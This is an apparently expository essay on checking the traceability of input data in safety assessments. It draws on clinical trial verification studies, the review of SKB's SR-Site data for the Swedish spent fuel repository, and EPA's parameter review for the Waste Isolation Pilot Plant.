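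Hamidi and colleagues describe a 2021 Cochrane review that compared monitoring strategies in eight prospective studies. It concluded with moderate certainty that monitoring focused on the greatest risks is not inferior to extensive on-site monitoring at finding critical and major problems. The reassuring explanation is that most of the extra checks were unnecessary. Hamidi and colleagues suggest another explanation, which is that source data verification (SDV) misses so much that doing less of it hardly changes the outcome. The two explanations call for different responses, and comparing the strategies doesn't show which one is right.

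One cancer trial shows that a full check can miss errors. *The Value of Source Data Verification in a Cancer Clinical Trial* (Tudur Smith, Stocken and colleagues, 2012) compared unverified data with data after 100 percent source data verification (SDV) in a trial of 533 patients. Most of the discrepancies were random copying errors, and correcting them changed one secondary analysis but not the main conclusions. The full check missed four patients who should not have been in the trial. *Impact of source data verification on data quality in clinical trials* (Andersen, Byrjalsen and colleagues, 2015) studied three further trials that combined complete and partial SDV. Hamidi and colleagues count it among the studies in which the errors found did not affect the results.

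The most detailed cost figures come from a COVID-19 trial that was designed to run without SDV. Staff filled in a short daily checklist for each patient, and some hospitals transferred laboratory results automatically. After the trial arms had closed, a funder demanded verification. Abbasi, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *Systematic data capture reduces the need for source data verification* that checkers reviewed the records of 333 patients and changed 1,234 of 340,532 data fields, or 0.36 percent. They added two adverse events and moved the day of recovery in nine cases, but no conclusion changed. The work took 61,073 person-hours and cost $6.1 million, or about $4,900 per changed field. The researchers were evaluating their own design. They too measured corrections, so how many errors the checkers missed is unknown. Still, the case for recording data properly at the start looks strong.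 For a safety case, the equivalent is a database that stores units and sources with each value and generates the code's input file directly.

Retrieving the records can also be a problem. In *Evaluation of source data verification in a multicentre cancer trial (PROTECT)* (Lane, Davis and colleagues, 2013), two experienced data managers checked data for randomly selected patients during nine visits to hospitals. They filled in fresh forms from the records without seeing the originals, which is a good way to avoid reading what one expects to read. They obtained 90 percent of the records they requested and spent an average of 51 minutes per patient. Under the financial standards, the missing 10 percent would count against the hospitals unless the auditor found another way to check.

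The clinical argument for less checking depends on averaging across many patients, which has no equivalent in safety cases. In a trial with hundreds of patients, one mistyped blood pressure barely changes the result, and random copying errors affect both treatment groups alike. A performance assessment may use one distribution for plutonium sorption throughout the rock, so a mistake in that distribution isn't averaged out.

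## A spot check of documents: the Swedish spent fuel repository

On 16 March 2011 SKB applied for a licence to build a repository for spent nuclear fuel at Forsmark, on the Baltic coast north of Stockholm. It plans to seal the fuel in copper canisters with cast-iron inserts and put each canister in a hole about 500 metres down in crystalline rock. A buffer of bentonite, a clay that swells when wet, will surround each canister, and more clay will fill the tunnels. The Swedish Radiation Safety Authority (SSM) hired outside experts to help review SR-Site, the safety assessment behind the application. It asked Galson Sciences, a British consultancy, to check whether a reader could trace the assessment's data. Baldwin and Hicks (2012) report the findings in *Documentation and Traceability of Data in SKB’s Safety Assessment SR-Site*.

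The reviewers read twelve QA documents, examined the Data Report as a whole, and then traced eight data sets from it through the supporting reports. They call their choice of data sets "arbitrary" and limited by the time available, although they picked some because of what they had seen in earlier reviews and others because the parameters were important. A spot check like this can't give an error rate for the other values. The reviewers also worked only from documents and didn't have the input files for SKB's models.

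### Rules rewritten after the work

The reviewers judged the QA documents reasonably comprehensive and thought they would create confidence in the results "if implemented correctly". Their main concern was that SKB issued version 4.0 of its instruction on supplying data to the Data Report after it had published both the Data Report, in December 2010, and the main SR-Site report, in March 2011. Baldwin and Hicks date version 4.0 to 5 May 2011 in one place and 22 June 2011 in another. According to the revision history, SKB had redefined who approves data qualification and softened several demands on the people who supply and use the data, so that the instruction matched the Data Report.

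The reviewers infer that staff hadn't followed the procedure and that SKB changed it afterwards to fit what they had done. SKB acknowledges in a footnote to the Data Report that it updated the instruction to reflect the process it actually applied. An accurate description of that process is useful to an auditor, but she also needs to know which rules governed which value, and the documents don't identify the parameters that SKB produced under the stricter version. The date of version 3.0 is also missing, because the revision table refers readers to the head of the first page, which gives only the date of the current version.

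The instruction for the final check of calculations against the Data Report didn't specify what to do if the preliminary and final values differed after a calculation was complete. SKB also had no central list of the data that each analysis used, so it is unclear how SKB made sure it had checked all of them. Staff could report errors in an issue tracking system, but SKB didn't require them to.

One of the reviewers' complaints looks unfounded. They point out that SKB's QA plan, which they date to July 2009, gives no sign that the second internal audit took place in the first half of that year. But their own document list gives the plan's approval date as 19 February, and a plan approved then would hardly record an audit scheduled for the following months. It was still reasonable to ask SKB whether the audit had happened.

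### A data report that other reports did not use

The purpose of SKB's Data Report was to compile and qualify the data SKB considered essential for long-term safety, which is narrower than it should be, since a data report ought to be where every analyst goes for input values. SKB identified the essential data by going through flowcharts of the assessment models and by examining every input to COMP23 and FARF31, the two codes that calculate how radionuclides move through the repository and the rock. The second method was a response to regulators' criticism of the previous Data Report. But SKB didn't record the criteria for calling a value essential, or who made the decision.

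The Data Report omits even some essential values. SKB qualified most canister data in its report on canister production, and much of the fuel, buffer and backfill data in similar production reports. No table shows where SKB qualified each parameter, so a reader has to search several reports and may still not learn whether it qualified a given value at all. For the fuel inventory and the clay densities, the Data Report refers readers to the production reports for scrutiny of the underlying sources, but Baldwin and Hicks found no discussion of such scrutiny there.

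The format of the Data Report was better. Each section follows the same twelve-part template, which separates the views of the experts who supply the data from the judgement of the team that uses them. SKB introduced this separation because regulators had found it hard to tell the two apart in the previous assessment. It works less well for the two of the eight data sets that the Data Report team supplied itself, those on canister defects and groundwater flow.

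Many other SR-Site reports took their data directly from the original sources and didn't cite the Data Report. SKB had told the reviewers in November 2008 that its process reports, which describe physical and chemical processes in the repository, would leave quantifying data to the Data Report. Yet the reviewers found that several of them discussed data extensively. Many modelling reports came out at the same time as the Data Report or earlier, so their inputs can't have come from it. The reviewers questioned whether the Data Report was useful to the people who produced the assessment.

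This also matters for the final check. If modellers take a value from the original source and someone else later copies it into the Data Report, the two copies can match only if both are correct.

### Eight traces

| Data set | What the reviewers found |
|---|---|
| Spent fuel inventory | Sources partly unpublished; half-lives changed after the calculation |
| Solubility | Some sources guessed; values entered in the transport code not tabulated |
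| Canister dimensions | In another report, which relies on an internal document |
| Copper emissivity | Different values in different reports, one without a source |
| Minimum copper thickness | Clear trace forward to the corrosion calculations |
| Canister defects | Clear trace forward to the transport calculations; some choices unexplained |
| Density and porosity of the clay | Small calculation errors; no report found that took the data from here |
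| Groundwater flow | Tables without a source; one with impossible statistics |

Solubility was the hardest data set to trace. An element's solubility limit is the highest concentration of it that can dissolve in the water inside a breached canister, so it restricts how much can escape. The Data Report gives equilibrium constants for chemical reactions rather than the limits themselves, and a spreadsheet called Simple Functions uses those constants to calculate the limits for COMP23.

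For the backward trace, the reviewers had tables of constants whose captions gave no sources, and a list of seven reports that might contain the values. They marked values found in one report in blue and values found in another in red. Most values seemed to come from these two reports, but some of the numbers didn't match. The reviewers couldn't obtain one of the seven, a Swiss database, in the time available, and assumed that the values they hadn't found came from there. They describe their method as partly "educated guess-work and word searches". They also checked which solid compound SKB had assumed to limit each element's concentration. Some of these choices matched tables of Belgian and French selections, but the reviewers found no source for others, including the uranium minerals coffinite and schoepite.

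The forward trace failed too. According to the Data Report, the spreadsheet uses the constants listed in that report. But the spreadsheet's documentation cites an earlier source and doesn't print the constants, so nobody can compare them without the file. SKB's report on radionuclide transport shows the calculated limits only as graphs, apart from one table of medians for a temperate climate. COMP23 can't change the limits over time, so SKB had calculated a single set for an equal mixture of four groundwaters, from temperate, permafrost, glacial and submerged periods. The reviewers concluded that the table can't contain the limits SKB used, because it is for temperate conditions.

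While reviewing its transport report, SKB had itself discovered that the uncertainty attached to an equilibrium constant was wrong, which made the solubility limits for plutonium too high. It corrected the graphs but left the wrong limits in every calculation case, because it had found the mistake so late. Limits that are too high allow more plutonium to dissolve, so the error probably made the calculated releases larger, if it affected them at all. But SKB's explanation doesn't give the wrong or correct uncertainty, or make clear whether the Data Report has the correct one. Baldwin and Hicks found that SKB had generally taken less care over uncertainties than over central values. In a probabilistic calculation, a wrong range can distort the result as much as a wrong best estimate.

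### Half-lives that changed after the calculation

SKB calculated how much of each radionuclide the fuel will contain in 2045, using half-lives of 127 years for silver-108m and 295,000 years for selenium-79. The Data Report team later recommended 438 years for silver and 377,000 years for selenium, based on measurements published in 2004 and 2007. SKB didn't repeat the calculation, and judged the inconsistency tolerable for silver. The reviewers reasonably ask why SKB hadn't agreed on the half-lives before doing the calculation.

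Baldwin and Hicks are less convincing about the consequences. They say the old half-lives make the inventory understate the activity, with the largest effect for silver in 2045. But for a given number of atoms, a longer half-life means fewer decays per year. With a half-life of 438 years instead of 127, silver-108m starts with 29 percent of the activity. Its atoms also disappear more slowly, so its activity exceeds the old figure after about 320 years. If the code produced roughly the right number of silver atoms, the old half-life overstated their activity in 2045.

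The reviewers also found it confusing that SKB still used the old specific activities (activity per mole) to convert the inventory into moles. SKB was probably right to do so. The code had calculated the activities with the old half-lives, so dividing them by the old specific activities gives back the number of atoms the code started from. With the new value, SKB would have overstated the amount of silver by a factor of 3.4. An auditor can use a mismatch between two documents to decide what to question, but needs a calculation to find out which number is wrong, or whether either is.

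SKB made another late change to the inventory that could mislead a future auditor. After most of the transport calculations were complete, it corrected the contribution of control rods from pressurised water reactors. The correction reduced the inventory of silver-108m to a quarter of its old value and that of cadmium-113m to about the same fraction. SKB applied the silver correction in a few calculation cases and made no other changes, because further changes would not have been visible in the published figures. The published results therefore represent the corrected inventory, but anyone who traces a result to the archived files will find the old inventory there and will need an appendix of the transport report to understand why.

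### Copper: a lost value and a clear trace

Emissivity measures how readily a surface radiates heat. SKB needs it to calculate the canister's temperature while there is still a gap between the copper and the clay. The previous assessment had used 0.1, based on measurements of a few canister lids. For SR-Site, SKB dropped the subject from the Data Report and referred readers to the canister production report, which doesn't mention emissivity. A process report uses 0.020 without giving a source and refers to a further report for the temperature calculations, but a search for "emissivity" in that report finds nothing. The reviewers eventually found the measurements in another report, published in 2009. Uppsala University had tested four lid samples in 2003 and obtained a mean of 0.0925.

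The value of 0.020 may be intentional, because SKB describes the calculation in the process report as deliberately pessimistic, and a surface that radiates less heat makes the canister hotter. If so, SKB should have recorded the reason beside the number. The 2009 report also raises, but does not answer, the question of how the copper surface will change over the years. Oxidised copper has an emissivity of about 0.6, and Baldwin and Hicks couldn't find where SR-Site deals with this.

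The minimum thickness of the copper shell was much easier to trace forward. The canister production report gives at least 47.5 millimetres for more than 99 percent of canisters. The Data Report rounds this down to 47, the value used in SKB's corrosion calculations. The reviewers praise an appendix in the report on those calculations that lists each input with its source. Such a list takes little time if the modeller writes it while choosing the inputs.

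The reviewers' background also affected what they could follow. They didn't understand the terms h7, d8 and H8 in the tables of canister dimensions. A mechanical engineer would have recognised these as standard codes for machining tolerances, though SKB could have added a note for other readers.

### Checking the arithmetic

The clay data can be checked with a pocket calculator. Porosity is the share of the volume that isn't solid, so it follows from the dry density $\rho_d$ and the density of the solid grains $\rho_g$. If water fills the pores, the saturated density is the dry density plus the mass of the water:

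$$n = 1 - \frac{\rho_d}{\rho_g}, \qquad \rho_s = \rho_d + n\,\rho_w$$

SKB used a grain density of 2,780 kilograms per cubic metre and a water density of 1,000. For buffer with a dry density of 1,562, the porosity is 1 − 1,562/2,780, or 43.8 percent, but the Data Report lists 43.5. For backfill with a dry density of 1,458, the porosity is 47.6 percent, so a cubic metre holds 476 kilograms of water and the saturated density is 1,934, but the Data Report lists 1,921.

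Baldwin and Hicks call the first difference a small discrepancy or typing mistake and the second inexplicable. Two guesses, which are not theirs, would explain both. The figure of 43.5 may be the average of 46 and 41, the porosities that the supplier gave for slightly less dense and slightly denser buffer. SKB's team had noticed that 46 should have been 47 at this grain density, but left it unchanged. The saturated density of 1,921 is what the formula gives for a dry density of 1,438, so someone may have got one digit of 1,458 wrong. Only SKB's worksheet could confirm either guess.

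The citations for the grain density itself are circular. The Data Report cites the buffer and backfill production reports for 2,780. Their appendices give the number without a source, but the main text of the buffer report cites a laboratory study. That study supports 2,780 but states that the buffer production report uses 2,750.

None of this seems to have affected the assessment. The Data Report lists hydrogeology, clay erosion and the combined effects of heat, water and stress as uses for these densities and porosities. The reviewers checked four reports on these subjects and found none that took the data from the Data Report. The erosion report came out more than a year before the Data Report.

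A table of groundwater flow has a more obvious error, visible without any other document. For one flow parameter, it gives a minimum of −8.61 and a maximum of −7.64, but a 5th percentile of −7.17 and a 95th percentile of −3.73. The maximum can't be lower than the 5th percentile. If the figures are base-10 logarithms, as seems likely, the 95th percentile is about 8,000 times the stated maximum. The reviewers didn't find this table in either of the two reports that SKB cites as its main sources, so they couldn't establish which numbers were wrong.

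### A correct value that nobody could trace

In one hypothetical case, SKB assumes that a canister has a pinhole through its copper shell. At first the small hole restricts what can escape, but at a later time, $t_{large}$, the damage becomes so extensive that the model no longer treats the canister as an obstacle. The previous assessment had represented $t_{large}$ by a probability distribution between 1 and 100,000 years. For SR-Site, SKB replaced the distribution with a single value of 10,000 years, rounded down from a reported mean of about 16,000. Baldwin and Hicks could not see how SKB had calculated the mean.

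The following calculation is not from their review, but it reproduces SKB's figure. The distribution is a right triangle on a logarithmic scale. If $x$ is the base-10 logarithm of the time in years, $x$ runs from 0 to 5 and its probability density rises in a straight line from zero to a peak at 5. The area under the line has to equal 1, so the density is $0.08x$. The mean time is then

$$\int_0^5 0.08\,x\,10^x\,dx \approx 0.08\left(\frac{5\times10^5}{\ln 10}-\frac{10^5}{(\ln 10)^2}\right) \approx 1.6\times10^4 \text{ years}$$

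SKB's mean was correct, but a competent reader couldn't tell, because SKB had left out the working. The reader could easily have averaged the logarithms and converted the result back to years, which gives a different answer, about 2,200.

Reproducing the mean doesn't settle whether SKB should have used it. A few very long times raise the mean, and half of the distribution lies below 3,400 years. SKB calls rounding to 10,000 years cautious, which is true compared with 16,000 years, but 64 percent of the times that SKB had previously considered possible were shorter than 10,000 years, and therefore more pessimistic. This matters little in SR-Site, because SKB uses the pinhole only to illustrate how the barriers work. If SKB had shown the calculation, though, the reviewers could have gone on to the more important question of whether the mean was the right value to use.

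### From small errors to large ones

Baldwin and Hicks conclude that the errors they found are unlikely to affect the calculations and arguments in the safety case, but they are concerned that so many simple, avoidable errors could mean there are significant ones elsewhere. A spot check can't support that concern statistically, but the way the errors arose does support it. SKB's staff copied numbers from report to report, assembled the Data Report late and often cited whole documents without a page or table. These practices extended beyond the eight data sets checked. If someone did type 1,438 for 1,458, the error changed the result by less than one percent, but the same mistake could as easily have occurred in the first digit.

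SKB's own review also did not catch the errors. Comparing the four numbers in the flow table would have shown that they were impossible, but apparently nobody did this. It is therefore hard to trust that the same process caught errors that take more work to find.

One reason to expect the remaining errors to be mostly small is that large errors are more likely to produce strange results, which people investigate. But this protection is weak for mistakes that reduce the calculated dose, such as the 80 in the sorption example. The review was also limited because the reviewers never saw the models' input files. If modellers didn't take the densities from the Data Report, density errors in that report are poor evidence about the numbers in the models.

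The reassuring half of their conclusion therefore also needs some care. They had good grounds for calling the density errors harmless, but they didn't know which solubility values SKB had entered into COMP23, so they couldn't judge how large any error might be. They recommended that SSM investigate solubility in more detail with access to the model files, and that recommendation seems to reflect their confidence better than the general statement does.

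### The same problem in earlier audits

In 2006 SKB published SR-Can, a preliminary assessment that gave the regulators a chance to comment before the licence application. Hicks and Baldwin audited its use of data and codes in 2008 and found that many reports didn't draw on the Data Report. They recommended that SKB cite particular sections and tables instead of whole documents. Baldwin and Hicks later found that SKB had followed this advice in much of the new Data Report but not in most of the other SR-Site reports. SKB had also extended a useful section on sources to every data set and explained some choices better, including the time it takes for water to form a continuous path through a pinhole. But other reports still didn't use the Data Report, which was the main problem.

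While SKB was preparing SR-Site, Baldwin and Hicks (2009) carried out a second review, *Review of SKB's Quality Assurance Programme*. They examined eight QA documents and tried to trace six groups of parameters from SR-Can back to experiments. They often had to go through several documents to reach any data. The values for how easily water flows through the buffer seemed to come from experiments in the mid-1990s, but the reviewers could not identify the experiments or how SKB had turned the results into model parameters. They also visited SKB's laboratories and found suitable QA procedures for the experiments they examined there.

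Baldwin and Hicks welcomed SKB's decision to make one person responsible for tracking data from the Data Report into the models. But they warned that SKB had written many of its procedures only recently and might not have time to apply them fully before the application. The 2011 rewrite of the instruction suggests their warning was right.

### What SKB could show in person

SSM continued its review despite the defects. *SSM's Evaluation of the Long-Term Safety of the Proposed Repository*, by two of its staff (Strömberg and Dverstorp, 2014), reports that after the initial review phase, which ended in late 2012, SSM found the application good enough in overall quality and completeness for an in-depth review. SSM had engaged almost 30 outside experts or organisations by then, so traceability was one consideration among many. Its staff had also begun independent modelling, at first mainly to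 reproduce SKB's calculations of the consequences. By early 2014 SSM had sent SKB about 60 requests for further information, and SKB had answered nearly all of them.

Reviewers at SSM could propose grading a problem red if it alone could decide the outcome of the licensing review, yellow if it could do so together with other problems, and green if it was not critical but was sensitive for other reasons. Strömberg and Dverstorp explain that SSM would not publish the grades because they were likely to change, so outsiders can't use them to tell how seriously SSM took the untraceable data.

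For the in-depth phase, SSM asked Galson Sciences to examine the QA of the groundwater modelling, which is important because groundwater flow affects how fast the buffer erodes and the copper corrodes. *QA in SKB's Groundwater Flow Modelling* (Hicks, 2014) is based on another reading of the documents and a meeting at SKB's offices on 24 April 2014. Hicks asked to see the procedures, evidence that people had used them, and the links between results in the application and the model runs that produced them.

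The meeting gave him a high level of confidence. SKB demonstrated how it stores input and output files and uses document numbers to trace a result to its model run. It had kept task descriptions and the minutes of the expert group that directed the modelling. SKB also said it had once needed the 2008 versions of one of its codes. It recovered the old source code, ran it with the old data and got the same results as with the current version, apart from some differences in salinity. Rerunning old code is a stronger test than finding a document, because it shows that the archived code and data still work.

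At the meeting, the reviewers also got an answer to their 2012 question about how SKB avoided depending on a single contractor for its models. SKB had a licence to run ConnectFlow, one of its two groundwater codes, but had no access to the source code and relied on the contractor AMEC to do the work. It used a second code partly to avoid relying entirely on AMEC. The contractors exchanged data through SKB's server, which left a record, but their questions to each other about the data were not always documented.

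Hicks's reading of the documents went much as it had in 2012. He could usually find the information behind the main report, but only after long searches through large documents, and in a few cases he found no explanation or source at all. Together, the document review and the meeting suggest that SKB had many more records than a reader could find through its reports. A reviewer who works from documents alone can establish that a trace is missing from them, but not that the developer has no record. The meeting was also limited as a check, because it concentrated on procedures and did not necessarily aim to check particular values. Showing that the system can trace a result is weaker evidence than tracing a result the auditor has chosen.

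### The Data Report of 2022

SKB has since replaced the Data Report, as part of the preliminary safety report for the repository. *Post-closure safety for the final repository for spent nuclear fuel at Forsmark* (2022) keeps the twelve-part template and the separation of suppliers from users. It requires suppliers to give the section, figure or table when citing a long document, and to identify the exact data set when citing a database, if necessary by the number of the delivery note. If suppliers follow these rules, readers won't have to search whole reports for a single number, as the reviewers did.

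SKB qualified data again only where it had updated them. Elsewhere it reproduced the SR-Site text and marked the headings to show this. It recalculated the fuel inventory but kept SR-Site's recommended values for solubility, the canister, the clay and the rock, with some revisions to the supporting text. Marking the reproduced sections is good practice because it shows an auditor how old each justification is, but any uncorrected errors are copied along with the text. One safeguard in SKB's procedure is that the user of the data should describe important shortcomings in the SR-Site data, including those the regulator identified.

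SKB also kept a rule the reviewers had objected to. Under this rule, suppliers need not scrutinise data from widely used textbooks and handbooks if they consider the data established facts. The reviewers had accepted that such data might be widely used but still wanted references. In April 2024 SKB issued a corrected version of the report to fix editorial errors. The notice at the front doesn't list the errors, so a reader who used the first version has to compare the two to find out whether a value changed.

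One part of the trace has become harder for outsiders to follow. For SR-Site, SKB published the reports that qualified the fuel, canister, buffer and backfill data in its technical report series, and reviewers could read them in English. SKB lists the new versions as internal documents in Swedish. SSM can presumably still obtain them, but a member of the public tracing the source of a canister dimension will get no further than a document number.

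## A review of every parameter: the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant

DOE built the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP) for rags, tools, sludges and other waste from nuclear weapons work, contaminated mostly with plutonium and americium. It buries the waste 655 metres down in a bed of salt, which slowly creeps and closes around it. In DOE's calculations almost nothing gets out unless somebody drilling for oil or gas hits the repository, and at the local drilling rate this happens about five times in 10,000 years. The drill bit then cuts out some waste (cuttings), and the drilling fluid erodes more from the wall of the hole (cavings). If corroding steel and decaying waste have produced enough gas, the pressure can also force loose waste into the hole (spallings) or push contaminated brine up to the surface.

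EPA started from all of the nearly 1,600 parameters behind DOE's October 1996 application, whereas the consultants in Sweden traced eight data sets through published reports. EPA's reviewers could also open the files at Sandia National Laboratories, which kept the parameter database for DOE.

### From 1,600 parameters to 58

EPA's reviewers obtained record packages for individual parameters from Sandia and looked for the source of each principal value and the reason for choosing it. According to EPA's *Overview of Major Performance Assessment Issues* (1998), they checked for the descriptions that § 194.23 requires and for an explanation of how each input was linked to its supporting data.

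The list became shorter in several rounds, for which EPA's *Parameter Justification Report* (1998) gives the counts:

| Stage | Parameters |
|---|---|
| Initial review | nearly 1,600 |
| Worth a more detailed evaluation | about 465 |
| Could affect the repository's performance | about 150 |
| Inadequately supported, according to EPA's letter to DOE | 58 |
| Changed for a new calculation | 22 |

EPA looked at records for every parameter but examined only 29 percent in detail. It picked parameters that seemed likely to affect releases, seemed poorly justified, or controlled important functions of the codes. It added others to test the general quality of Sandia's documentation.

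EPA found extensive documentation for most values, but it was not satisfied that the list of parameters was complete or that it could trace how staff had reduced the data. DOE had to supply a comprehensive parameter database, a database of the values based on experiments, and "roadmaps" linking parameters to their sources. It also had to complete the record packages and provide the background to values reused from a 1992 assessment. For 149 parameters based on professional judgement, DOE had to explain why it hadn't used a formal panel of experts. EPA accepted the explanation for all but one, the size of the waste particles.

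A roadmap written in 1997 can show that a value agrees with a source, but it is weaker evidence that the analyst used that source when choosing the value. It therefore doesn't fully replace a record made at the time.

On 19 March 1997 EPA sent DOE the 58 parameters in three lists. The first had 13 parameters for which EPA had found no supporting data. EPA wanted measurements, experiments or a formal expert judgement to support any of these that were critical. The second list had five parameters for which DOE's records supported a different value or range from the one in the application. The third had 40 parameters whose chosen values EPA still questioned after reading the supporting information.

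DOE answered with more documents, and EPA did its own analyses. The next table sorts the 58 parameters by EPA's stated reason for closing each case.

| Ground for the challenge | Listed | Little effect on the model | Records accepted | Value changed or replaced | No longer needed after a model change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No supporting data found | 13 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Records supported another value | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
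| Questionable value or range | 40 | 17 | 8 | 14 | 1 |

All five values that conflicted with DOE's records had to be changed or replaced by another parameter, but only two of the 13 without supporting data did. Five of those 13 describe how layers of anhydrite, a brittle rock within the salt, fracture under pressure. In a letter of 15 April, less than four weeks after the challenge, DOE explained that these values were based on experiments, which the reviewers hadn't found through Sandia's files. These are too few cases for a general rule, but a conflict with the records seems a much worse sign than records that are hard to find.

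The last two columns also explain why EPA's counts of changed parameters differ. EPA reports 22 in one document and 24 in another, and the table of changes has 23 rows. The 24 appears to be the number left from the 58 after EPA resolved 34 through documents or sensitivity analysis, and it includes three parameters that DOE no longer needed. The table has 23 rows instead of 22 because waste permeability takes up two.

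### Which doubtful values mattered

To find out which of the doubtful values could affect the result, EPA ran 40 sensitivity analyses covering about 80 inputs. It gave an input, or a group of inputs, a low and a high value and compared the output with a baseline, usually DOE's own value or the middle of DOE's range. For one output $Y$, the average absolute change in percent is

$$S = 50\left(\frac{|Y_{\text{low}}-Y_{\text{base}}|}{Y_{\text{base}}}+\frac{|Y_{\text{high}}-Y_{\text{base}}|}{Y_{\text{base}}}\right)$$

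EPA used a threshold of 25 percent. Many of the outputs were intermediate quantities such as gas pressure, and EPA warns that the total release usually changes by a much smaller percentage.

| Input | Values tried | Average change | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permeability of the empty experimental area | Down to a millionth of DOE's value | None | No longer in question |
| Volume of a brine pocket under the site | 3.4 to 17 million cubic metres | 1% | Changed anyway |
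| Permeability of a concrete borehole plug | $10^{-18}$ to $10^{-11}$ m² | 101% | Changed |
| Resistance of the waste to erosion | 0.01 to 10 pascals | 1,413% | Changed |
| Permeability of the anhydrite | DOE's full range | 2,347% | Kept |
| Density of materials in the waste | All at the minimum or all at the maximum | 70,000 to 104,000% | Kept |

For both anhydrite permeability and waste density, EPA treated the high sensitivity as a reason to examine DOE's values more closely, not as grounds for rejecting them. It kept DOE's anhydrite permeability because DOE had good data from five tests in the rock and 31 in the laboratory, collected under a proper QA programme. The sensitivity to waste density was enormous because it was calculated by assuming that all the waste had the lowest or highest density reported. After studying the inventory, EPA concluded that DOE's averages were realistic.

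A wrong value can make its own parameter look unimportant, as the mistyped sorption coefficient of 80 did. EPA partly avoided this problem by taking many of its low and high values from measurements instead of varying DOE's number slightly. But EPA mainly chose inputs it already doubted, so an error in a value that looked well supported might never have reached this stage.

Changing one input at a time can also hide effects that depend on several inputs together. Humic colloids, tiny organic particles that can carry radioactive elements in brine, changed the outputs by 3 percent when varied alone and by 51 percent when EPA also varied solubility. EPA reasonably attributed most of the 51 percent to solubility, which it could do because it had run both analyses.

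EPA accepted some parameters because they had little effect on the results, which did not necessarily make their values traceable. It initially found no measurements, experiments or formal expert judgement behind the permeability of the experimental area, for example, but closed the case because the value made no difference to the results. Judging by the reasons in its tables, EPA closed 21 of the 58 cases mainly because of low sensitivity. This is a sensible way to save effort, provided that somebody repeats the sensitivity analysis when the model changes.

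### How easily the waste erodes

The parameter with the greatest effect on total releases was the waste's shear resistance, which is how strongly moving fluid must drag on the waste to start eroding it. Nobody can measure this for waste that has been decaying underground for thousands of years. DOE based its range on studies of erosion in San Francisco Bay mud and on the mean particle size of the waste, and sampled values uniformly between 0.05 and 10 pascals.

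EPA noticed that DOE had given a similar property a very different value in the spallings calculation. It required DOE to derive the shear resistance from particle sizes estimated by a panel of experts. From these, DOE calculated a range of 0.64 to 77 pascals, which made the waste stronger than in the application and would have reduced the releases. To be cautious, DOE proposed to keep the old minimum of 0.05 pascals, raise the maximum to 77 and sample on a logarithmic scale. EPA accepted the proposal.

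The new distribution is more conservative than DOE's original, even though it allows much stronger waste, because it makes weak waste more likely, and weak waste causes the large releases. Its mean is about 10.5 pascals, twice the old one, but its median is about 2 pascals instead of 5. Under the new distribution, 41 percent of the samples fall below 1 pascal, compared with fewer than 10 percent under the original. An auditor who compared only the minimum and maximum would probably have concluded that the new distribution was less conservative.

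### The chance of hitting brine

Some boreholes near WIPP have struck pockets of pressurised brine in the rock below the salt. If a future driller went through the waste and into such a pocket, the brine could carry radioactive material upward. DOE set the probability of hitting one at 0.08, based on a statistical analysis of encounters in the area. But Sandia's analysis of an electromagnetic survey of the site had put the probability between 0.10 and 0.55, with an expected value of 0.25. DOE argued that the brine sits in nearly vertical fractures, which a vertical borehole could easily miss, but did not use this argument to calculate a probability.

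EPA tested probabilities from 0.01 to 0.60 and found that they hardly changed the curves for total releases. It still required DOE to sample uniformly from that range, which raised the median from 0.08 to 0.305. EPA said it did so because it disagreed with DOE's technical approach and because members of the public had raised concerns. It rejected a probability of 1 because that would require one known brine reservoir to extend under the whole site and to yield enough brine wherever a driller struck it.

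EPA could have dropped the parameter because the results were not very sensitive to it, as it did with many others. Changing the value was probably better, because the original did not reflect quantitative evidence in DOE's own files and correcting it took little extra work once DOE was running a new calculation anyway.

### A value that the code did not use

EPA also questioned DOE's value for the permeability of the waste. DOE had used a uniform distribution when combining the permeabilities of the different waste materials. The correct calculation used a different distribution and raised the value from 1.7 × 10⁻¹³ to 2.4 × 10⁻¹³ square metres. On 25 April 1997 EPA told DOE to enter the new value under the parameter BLOWOUT-APORO, which the documentation of the cuttings code listed as an input.

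The final version of the code did not use that parameter. EPA discovered this on further review and told DOE to change the two other parameters that did supply the waste permeability. Without this second instruction, the database would have contained the corrected number while the calculation continued to use the old one. EPA had found the arithmetic error by tracing the value backward, but it also needed to trace the value forward to ensure that the correction reached the calculation.

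Three more of the 58 parameters had no role in the calculation: the roughness of the borehole wall, the compressibility of the waste and one of the entries for brine pocket volume. EPA had questioned them because they were in the database or the code documentation. The reviewers could have saved this time by first listing the values that each code read.

### Errors in EPA's own report

The review produced thousands of numbers, and EPA copied some of them incorrectly. For example, EPA reports that DOE gave the waste a cementation strength of "700 psi (6,895 Pa)", but 6,895 Pa is 1 psi, and 700 psi is about 4.8 million Pa. Elsewhere in the report, EPA describes testing a value 700 times DOE's, so DOE's figure must have been 1 psi.

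EPA's summary table gives DOE's steel corrosion rate a maximum of 1.59 × 10⁻¹⁴ metres per second and a median of 7.94 × 10⁻¹⁴, five times the maximum. The discussion of the parameter gives the correct median, 7.94 × 10⁻¹⁵. SKB's groundwater table had the same kind of impossible statistics.

The entry for the concrete plug is harder to interpret. EPA explains that it wanted the logarithm of the permeability to vary uniformly between −19 and −17, which makes the median −18. The table gives −17.3, which is the median if the permeability itself varies uniformly over the same range. This median permeability is five times higher. Only DOE's input file could show which distribution the new calculation used.

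### The calculation with EPA's values

EPA called the new calculation the Performance Assessment Verification Test. DOE ran it with the same methods as in the application, but with EPA's parameter values and corrected versions of several codes. DOE also dropped its assumption that warning markers and archived records would prevent 99 percent of drilling for 600 years. The test produced 300 release curves.

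EPA measures releases in units that take account of how much waste the repository holds and how dangerous each radioactive element is. The chance of releasing more than 1 unit in 10,000 years must be below 0.1, and the chance of releasing more than 10 units must be below 0.001. (In one sentence of the *Overview* the second probability appears as 0.0001, but *CARD No. 23 Models and Computer Codes*, part of the same certification review, has 0.001.)

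Mean releases in the test were up to three times those in the original calculation. At a probability of 0.1, the mean release in both was at most 0.2 units, against a limit of 1. At a probability of 0.001, it was at most 1 unit, against a limit of 10. EPA describes the results as an order of magnitude below the limits. That fits the figure at 0.001, but the figure at 0.1 shows only that the mean release was at least a factor of five below the limit.

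Much of the increase came from changes that allowed gas pressure to build up. DOE had assumed that an old borehole would fill with material about as permeable as silty sand. EPA thought the borehole plugs might last longer and lowered the minimum permeability from 10⁻¹⁴ to 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ square metres. With less gas escaping, the pressure was more often high enough to cause spallings. The largest volume of brine reaching the surface in one intrusion rose from 55 to 200 cubic metres.

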